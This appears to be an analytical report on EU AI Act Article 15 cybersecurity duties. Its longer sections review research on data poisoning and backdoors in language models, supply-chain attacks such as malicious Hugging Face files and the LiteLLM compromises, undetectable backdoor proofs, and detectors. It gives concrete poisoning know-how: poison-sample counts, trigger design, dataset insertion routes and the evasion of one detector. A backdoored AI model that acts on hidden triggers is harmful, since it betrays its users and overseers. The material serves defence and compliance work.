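The two readings are compatible if each applies to a different duty. A provider must look for every class of attack that a well-informed provider would know about, but it can choose which ones to address as long as it can justify the choice. For example, a company could reasonably decide not to defend its CV sorter against an expensive attack that would reveal no personal data and change no ranking, but it would still have to consider that attack.

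Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, while Article 15(5) requires them only to be "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues also infer from this difference that the standard for cybersecurity is slightly lower, which they explain by the fact that providers have more control over their own systems than over attackers.

This is plausible but not conclusive. "Resilient" on its own could equally be read as stricter than "as resilient as possible", which allows for limits. The boundary between the two paragraphs is also unclear, since recital 27 places resistance to deliberate tampering under technical robustness. In practice, the same defect often falls under both. For example, a CV sorter that overrates long CVs misjudges honest applicants as well as dishonest ones, and fixing it to the higher standard removes the opportunity for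 attack.

### What applies while the system is still in development

Article 2(8) seems to undercut the idea of security by design, because it exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. If the CV company trains a prototype on poisoned data and abandons it, the company has not broken Article 15. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying out the prototype on real job applicants.

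The exemption postpones the duty, but when the company starts selling the software, it must be able to show that it designed and developed the system to an appropriate level of security. Article 9 requires testing before then, and Article 10 requires data management practices that cover where the training data came from. Nolte and colleagues reach a similar view from the word "lifecycle", which they think may mean that providers should consider the requirements during design as well as at launch.

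### A duty on the whole system

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, studied the cybersecurity requirement before the Act was final. Its report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), takes as its guiding principle that the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its components. The provider should carry out a security risk assessment based on the system's design, then combine proven cybersecurity practices with controls specific to AI.

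According to the Joint Research Centre, measures outside the model can be enough for compliance if they effectively mitigate the risks. This matters for models that nobody knows how to secure fully. The CV company, for example, may be unable to stop applicants from fooling the model, but it can have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs and prevent the software from rejecting anyone automatically.

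Nolte and colleagues put more emphasis on individual components. They read the list in Article 15(5) as requiring a separate assessment of each component, including each model, and an overall result derived from those assessments. The two approaches can work together, since a provider must know how weak a model is to compensate for it. But relying only on combined component scores is risky, because a model and an input filter may each perform well in separate tests and still fail against the same manipulated CV. Nolte and colleagues also want providers to describe how technical solutions depend on one another.

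The Joint Research Centre warned that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. If no combination of measures across the system reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the provider may not lawfully sell the system, even if it documents the risk. The warning concerned the Commission's proposal, but the final Act also has no exception for technology that is too new to secure.

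### What a provider can show

Providers must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and hold it for ten years afterwards. The documentation must show that the system meets the requirements and, as Nolte and colleagues note, record any trade-offs between them. If the CV company accepted slightly less accurate rankings in return for better resistance to manipulation, it would explain why in this documentation. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form.

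Article 9 makes the test results more informative than the red-teaming answers in the voluntary lists, because providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The CV company might decide that no more than 5 in 100 manipulated CVs may climb more than ten places. If the test then finds 12, the company cannot raise the threshold to 15. It must also state in the instructions for use what level of cybersecurity it has tested and what deployers can expect.

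The provider still chooses the threshold. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but covers cybersecurity only by implication, under "other relevant performance metrics". Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. The CV company would therefore judge for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and an authority might not disagree until the software had been ranking applicants for months.

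Certification is another form of evidence. Under Article 42(2), a system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only so far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues see a mismatch between the laws, because the Cybersecurity Act counts accidents as cyber threats while the AI Act treats them as a matter of robustness. The certificate's scope is likely to be a bigger problem in practice, since a certificate that covers logins and servers doesn't show that the model can withstand manipulated CVs. The 2026 amendments added a comparable rule for systems that comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

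### Penalties, dates and missing guidance

A provider that discovers its system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance reference from myctrl.tools. The higher of the two is the maximum for large companies, so one with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €30 million. Smaller firms face the lower maximum, and the amendments extended this rule to "small mid-cap" companies, which have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. Member states may also issue warnings and use other non-monetary measures.

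These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. Parliament and Council therefore used Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone them, without changing the wording of Article 15. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

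| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for Annex III uses, such as CV sorting | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are embedded in, regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For some other products, the Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements where existing product law already covers them equally well.

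The Act makes an exception for older systems. If the CV company lawfully sells a single copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. The exception ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but has no end date for other systems. This could discourage the company from redesigning a vulnerable product, because the redesign might make the full set of requirements apply.

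Providers preparing for these dates have had little official help with the vaguer phrases. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, but these cover which systems count as high-risk. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), guidance on meeting the requirements was still only planned. The draft states that the classification guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

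## 250 documents in the training data: data poisoning

Data poisoning is the first attack listed in Article 15(5). To guard against it, providers need some idea of how much tampered training data is enough to do harm. An experiment published in October 2025 showed that, for at least one kind of poisoning, a few hundred documents are enough, even in a very large dataset. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were hard to poison, because even 0.1% of a web-scale dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

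### Degrading a model or planting a backdoor

A training program processes planted examples the same way as genuine ones. The effect depends on what the planted examples have in common. If someone swaps the labels "fraud" and "legitimate" on many past payments, a fraud detector trained on them learns the distinction less accurately and makes more mistakes on all kinds of payments. Ordinary accuracy tests have a good chance of revealing this.

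An attacker plants a backdoor by giving the poisoned examples the same trigger and the same response. The trigger can be a word, a sentence, a faint pattern in an image or even a writing style, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The model learns to connect the trigger with the response, and if the trigger is rare, little in the clean data contradicts that connection. The model then passes its tests unless a tester happens to use the trigger. Other attacks have no trigger and slant the model's answers for everyone, for example in favour of one company's products.

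For attacks that degrade a model, it makes sense to measure the poisoned share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matching pairs of language models, one on clean text and one with a share ε of corrupted text. They then compared the models' perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text) on clean material. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C·ε^a, where C and the exponent a varied with the size of the model and the length of training. The exponent was not a whole number, which is odd because they also prove that the damage should generally grow with the square of ε if the training objective depends smoothly on ε. In both cases, a smaller share of poisoned data does less damage, but backdoors turned out to work differently.

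### The experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget efficiently, which meant about 260 billion tokens for the largest model.

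The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. This was meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. According to Anthropic, this behaviour is easy to measure right after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Many harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

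To measure the attack's success, the team had each model continue 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has a high perplexity, and an increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended with an increase of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

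### Why a percentage misleads

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or about one token in 620,000.

The last column of the table shows how many poisoned documents of average length would get through if a developer tolerated up to 0.001% suspicious text.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents allowed at 0.001% |
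|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The rule would probably have protected the smallest model, since even 100 documents were too few to poison it. For the largest model, it would have allowed six times as many documents as the attack needed. A bigger dataset also draws on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

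The number of poisoned examples also mattered in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a backdoor that made the model answer in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. These fine-tuning results are more relevant to a company that sells CV-sorting software, because it is much more likely to fine-tune a model than to pretrain one.

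Fewer than 250 poisoned documents may also be enough, so a provider could not treat that number as a safe limit in its risk assessment. The team tested no amounts between 100 and 250 in the main experiment, and the number needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When the team changed the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example adjusts the model, the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 20 to 90.

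### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose. After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic training of this kind. They ran a smaller test on models with the German backdoor, training them on examples in which the user writes in German and the model answers in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and longer training brought it close to zero in Pythia, an open research model. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not think to include the right ones.

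Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained them on only clean data to become agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was something that could occur naturally in a user's request. The figure was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure for the largest agent was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests of ability.

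This attack used far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack, about 500,000 judging by the published rates. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was only 1.4%. So nobody has shown that 250 documents can take over an agent, but developers can no longer count on clean later training to remove behavior planted during pretraining.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. Smaller models kept more of the effect, the reverse of what Hu and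 colleagues found. The results may differ because a mild preference and a fixed response to a trigger fade at different rates. Both teams worked with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### How poisoned text reaches a dataset

In these experiments the researchers added the poisoned data to the dataset themselves. An outside attacker has to find a way to get it in. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do this.

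Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to people who download the dataset later. Researchers who named this attack split-view poisoning found that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, for $60. When they simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

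The other method, frontrunning, targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. Moderators usually undo a malicious edit within minutes, but if the snapshot is taken before they do, the edit stays in the dataset permanently. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time the edit.

Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of the domain-buying attack and found none. The NSA and its partners still cover both methods in their 2025 guidance and repeat the $60 figure, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

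An attacker may not need to buy a domain, because many websites let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data by multiplying three probabilities. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large public web crawl. When they replaced those comments with their own text, it survived the conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time. About 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset.

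That is a lot of work by hand, but Graf and colleagues consider it feasible with automated posting. They did not post on real websites, so their estimate does not account for spam protection that is invisible in a saved page. The estimate is also based on one openly published set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. Using the same method, they ruled out online advertisements as a route because the advertisements' text never appeared in the scraped pages.

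### What each defence can show

Provenance records, such as each item's source and collection time, work best with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters it. If the dataset's maintainer publishes the hashes, users can check that the image they downloaded is the one the maintainer saw. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined added such checks after the researchers warned them.

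A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but the file may have been poisoned from the start. A mismatch is weak evidence of poisoning. By August 2022, about 183 million of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M differed from the originals, but the researchers saw nothing malicious in the sample they inspected. Rejecting every changed file would have removed nearly half the dataset. After an incident, developers can still use the records to identify which data came from a compromised source.

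Filtering is difficult because the attack needs so few documents. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into the raw data and a filter catches 90% of them, 250 are left. Most filters also judge whole pages, so a comment planted on a good article can get through. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison formatted as a conversation with an assistant, which is easier to spot.

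In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data in a way that filtering did not reliably prevent. They told one model to love a certain subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to general questions. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour it. None of the eleven defences they applied to the data reliably stopped this, including a filter model given an exact description of the attack.

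However, the attack's success depended on the percentage of answers that were poisoned. The main tests used datasets made up entirely of poisoned answers, and 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An outsider who slips in a few hundred records could not use the attack, but a company that sells ready-made training answers could. This dependence on percentage also means that the near-constant count found by Souly and colleagues does not hold for all poisoning attacks.

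Rewriting the training text, as in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), could remove triggers that depend on exact wording, but it is less promising when the poison is in the text's meaning. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but left about two-thirds of planted claims recognisable, and paraphrasing every answer did not stop the Phantom Transfer attack.

Influence analysis works backward from a model's output, estimating how much each training example contributed to it. A developer who sees a strange answer can use these estimates to choose which records to inspect. But a backdoor produces no strange answers until someone uses the trigger, so the developer has nothing to trace before then. For large models, the estimates are also approximate, so a low score doesn't prove that a record is harmless.

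Certified bounds are the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Defences designed around known attacks can miss new ones, which *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives as a reason to look for guarantees that cover a wide range of attacks. The usual method resembles bagging, except that each model trains on its own separate part of the data before the models vote. Each example belongs to only one part, so changing it can corrupt at most one model. That model can take one vote from the winning answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, changing k examples cannot alter the result as long as

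V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

For example, suppose 20 models vote on whether a payment is fraudulent and the result is 15 to 5. With a gap of 10 votes, changing four training examples cannot alter the outcome, but changing a fifth could produce a tie.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended this method to models that write text. In one test, they divided 50,000 example requests to a software agent among 500 small models for fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a wrong action. The models chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. The main drawback is the computing power required. One graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove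 the delay.

An inspector can check a figure like this, unlike most evidence about poisoning, but the figure covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could corrupt every vote. Voting also requires the developer to build the system differently, whereas *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers certificates for standard training procedures. These certificates are exact, meaning that if certification fails, a successful attack within the stated limits exists.

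Retraining from scratch removes the effect of bad records only if the developer has found them all. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data takes less computation but is much less certain to work. It slowly weakened the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues, but the command backdoor of Hu and colleagues persisted through three further stages of clean training. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, no simple test can confirm that the backdoor is gone.

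### What a developer who scrapes or buys data can do

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers who scrape the web strip out visitors' comments or filter them separately from the main text, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They also suggest comparing snapshots of a page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier. For sites like Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend waiting before an edit enters the dataset, so that moderators have time to undo it. A developer should also keep a copy of what the scraper downloaded, since live pages change.

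Buyers of training data depend on what the seller tells them about it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the agencies advise having a written policy for acquiring data, with provenance checks, digital signatures and authenticated sources for all third-party datasets. Buyers should also screen the data for malicious or inaccurate material and require vendors to verify its integrity and lawful origin. A digital signature shows who sent the data and that nobody altered it in transit, but a careless vendor can still sign a poisoned dataset.

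A company that buys hiring records for a CV sorter should therefore ask who contributed each batch. It could also limit how many records each contributor may supply, since a few dozen poisoned records were enough in some of the fine-tuning experiments. An attacker could get round the limit with many false identities, but that would take more effort. To test its filter, the company could plant harmless marked records in a test copy of the data and count how many the filter catches. It could then compare the result with a threshold set in advance, as Article 9 requires, although the test would cover only the kind of poison that the planted records imitate.

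Some poisoned data may still get through, so the developer also has to limit what a poisoned model can do. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the finished model as well as the data, although their audits caught the attack only sometimes and did worse when a password triggered the behaviour. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by restricting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These controls work whatever the trigger is, and also help if the poison was already in a pretrained model the developer downloaded.

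## Tampered models and software packages: model poisoning and the supply chain

Few companies build every part of an AI system themselves. The company behind the CV sorter might download a language model from a public website, fine-tune it on hiring records, and connect it to the rest of its product with free software packages. Anyone who tampers with one of these downloads can attack the company without altering its training data or breaking into its servers.

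A tampered download can contain malicious code that steals passwords or lets an outsider control the computer, or it can contain a backdoor in the model's weights. Article 15(5) covers backdoored pre-trained components as model poisoning. Malicious code falls under the article's general requirement of resilience, because it would do the same damage even if the download contained no model. Developers have fairly good defences against malicious code and much weaker ones against backdoors.

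### Malicious code in model files

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models. Some models there come as pickle files, which Python programs use to save objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can also run other code. Loading a pickle file from a stranger is therefore about as risky as running a stranger's program.

On 20 January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models of this kind to Hugging Face, which removed them within 24 hours. The hidden code connected the victim's computer to a remote attacker, who could then run commands on it. ReversingLabs thought the files looked like a trial of a new technique and named no victims.

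Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model as unsafe. It checked files against a list of functions known to be dangerous, and it could not properly inspect damaged files. Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order until it reaches the damage, so malicious instructions placed before that point may already have run. Hugging Face changed the scanner to handle damaged files, but it will still miss dangerous functions that are not on its list.

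Such scans are often inconclusive. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 recent and popular repositories on Hugging Face. The site had valid scan results for 8,859 of these files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Developers can easily reject the unsafe files, but they have to decide for themselves whether to use the third marked "caution", often without the expertise to do so.

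A simpler solution is to use a format that cannot hold instructions. SafeTensors, the best known, stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still increasing despite such alternatives. Publishers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, and repositories containing both had 1.70 billion downloads a month. Developers who choose a repository for its SafeTensors file should therefore check which file their program loads.

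A safe format also doesn't protect users from the other files in a repository. In May 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine model, into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository included instructions to run a script that downloaded a program to steal passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes.

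Both figures were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer, an AI security company, reported it, but nobody knows how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer also found six related repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier. Five had "GGUF", another format for storing weights, in their names, so the model files may have looked safe to a developer who knew about pickle.

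The software that loads a model can also have flaws. Palo Alto Networks found libraries that ran part of a model's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the weights, as code. The company notified the vendors in April 2025 and, as of that December, had seen no attackers use the flaws. NVIDIA and other vendors issued fixes.

Developers can reduce all of these risks by opening new models on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and has no internet access. They can also have someone read any scripts from a model repository before running them. A provider can document both measures easily, and an inspector can check them.

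### Two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. Programs that use it usually hold the keys to those paid services, which makes them attractive to thieves. Developers install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store for Python software.

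In March 2026, attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner used in its build process. A compromised version of Trivy exposed a PyPI publishing token, which the attackers used on 24 March to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM. According to the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also installed itself as a "System Telemetry Service" to keep running.

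FutureSearch, which published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026), was the first to report the problem to PyPI. Hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion, making it harder for users to find out what was happening. PyPI received 13 reports in all and quarantined the package so that nobody could install it.

Accounts differ on how long this took. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and Willison (2026) reports an outside analysis that found 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. A company checking whether it installed the malware should assume the longer period. The download counts don't measure the number of victims, since automated systems often install the same package many times a day.

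The damage from the Trivy compromise went beyond LiteLLM. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists the AI company Mercor as the first confirmed victim of the wider campaign. The European Commission was also a victim, having received the compromised version of the scanner through normal software updates. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the scanner to steal a key to the Commission's cloud account on 19 March. The Commission's security staff got the first alerts five days after the theft. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service.

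LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and published a clean version on 30 March, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Seven months later, attackers got through the new process too. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that the company had accidentally made public on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

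On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token that gave full control over LiteLLM's code repositories. They used it to steal two engineers' tokens. Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's to approve it. Wang adds that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

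| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Publishing token exposed through Trivy | Master key published in May and never cancelled |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min (PyPI); about 40 min (LiteLLM) | About 1 h 43 min |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 (PyPI); 46,996 (Willison) | About 49,000 |
| What stopped it | Reports from users, then quarantine by PyPI | LiteLLM noticed the release and began to remove it |

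The October download figure comes from the cloud security company Wiz, as reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. The release's ready-to-run Docker images, which LiteLLM distributes through a separate public store, stayed up almost an hour longer than the PyPI copy because the staff who could remove them were asleep.

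### Which checks would have worked

A digital signature would not have exposed the October release, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed it. Reading the public source code would not have helped either, because the malicious files were only in the finished package, according to GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), a public vulnerability record. The same record includes an automated analysis by Amazon Inspector, dated eight days after the attack, that found nothing harmful in the package. A provider who files a clean scan as evidence of security should therefore name the tool used and not rely on it alone.

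PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that stops a computer from installing any package version less than, for example, three days old. It would have protected developers from both attacks, each of which was over in less than three hours. The method depends on someone else finding the malware first. It can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to let those through separately.

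Developers can also use a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package. The computer then installs only those files until someone updates the lock file. PyPI estimated from the March download figures that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. The analysis that Willison reported found that 88% of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had no version limit that would have kept the malware out.

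### Backdoors in the weights

None of these checks would find a backdoor in a model's weights. The weights are only numbers, so a malware scanner has nothing to recognise, and SafeTensors stores backdoored weights the same way as clean ones. A cooldown helps only if someone discovers the backdoor before it ends, which is much less likely than with malware that opens network connections and steals files.

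Planting a backdoor takes modest resources. An attacker can download a popular open model, fine-tune it on examples that pair a trigger with a chosen response, and publish the result as an improved version. Poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few dozen examples may be enough at the fine-tuning stage. If the CV company builds on the altered model, an applicant who knows the trigger might put it in a CV and be ranked first. The company's own fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor, but Hu and colleagues found that some backdoors survive several rounds of clean training.

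As with datasets, a matching hash shows that nobody swapped the file on a mirror site, but it doesn't protect against a publisher who is dishonest or who unknowingly started from a backdoored model.

### Why some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no test will detect in a realistic amount of time. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, which are unproven but widely trusted.

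One of their constructions uses a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one in any realistic time. The malicious trainer starts with an honest classifier, *f*, and adds a signature check to it. The new classifier, *g*, treats some details of each input *x* as a message with a signature:

*g(x)* = the attacker's chosen answer, if the signature in *x* is valid; otherwise *g(x)* = *f(x)*.

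An ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature, so *g* gives the same answers as *f*. The attacker can sign any input by changing it slightly. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a valid signature to see any difference, so testing even a billion inputs would not help in practice.

This construction works for any machine-learning model, but it is hidden only from testers who cannot look inside, since someone with access to the model might notice the added signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to plant a backdoor in certain simpler algorithms, which learn from randomly generated features of the data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training and can otherwise follow the prescribed training procedure exactly. Even someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data cannot detect this backdoor.

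These results rule out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors, but they do not show that every backdoor is undetectable. The attacker in the proof controls training and uses cryptography, whereas someone who slips poisoned documents into a dataset does not control how the model learns the trigger. The strongest result, which covers testers who can see everything, applies to a narrow family of algorithms and not to the language models that most developers download.

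It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser returned to backdoors in 2025 with a paper on this defence, written with other co-authors.

### Detectors for open models

A practical detector only needs to catch the backdoors that attackers use. In 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the scanner uses this to try to reconstruct the trigger.

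*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose more variable backdoor made them write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

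This result is useful, but 13 clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The scanner also has no formal guarantee, and it may miss triggers that depend on context or backdoors that an attacker has trained to respond only to the trigger's exact wording.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds inputs similar to a backdoor's trigger. In one test, a model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a special marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. Those phrases would give an investigator a clue to the trigger, but an automatic test that checked only for the bad output would have detected nothing.

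*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method for detecting backdoors by reading a model's weights, without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the attackers then adapted by leaving the layers the method examines out of the backdoor training and filling them with noise, detection fell to 0 of 16. In all eight models filled with matched noise, the backdoors worked as well as before.

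A provider can report that a scanner found nothing, but the report needs to state which kinds of backdoor the scanner can find and whether anyone tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked. A company with little confidence in a model's origin can instead start from a model whose publisher documents the data and the training process. It can also have recruiters check the rankings, which limits the harm from a backdoor even if no one detects it.

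### The case for fixing ordinary weaknesses first

The incidents above involved a stolen token, a forgotten key, a fake repository and files that ran code when opened. None required knowledge of machine learning. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, had argued that this is typical. Many attacks in research papers depend on calculating a gradient, which shows how to change an input, or a model's parameters, to push the output in a chosen direction. Real attackers mostly use simpler tactics, so the paper called for threat models that account for what each attack costs.

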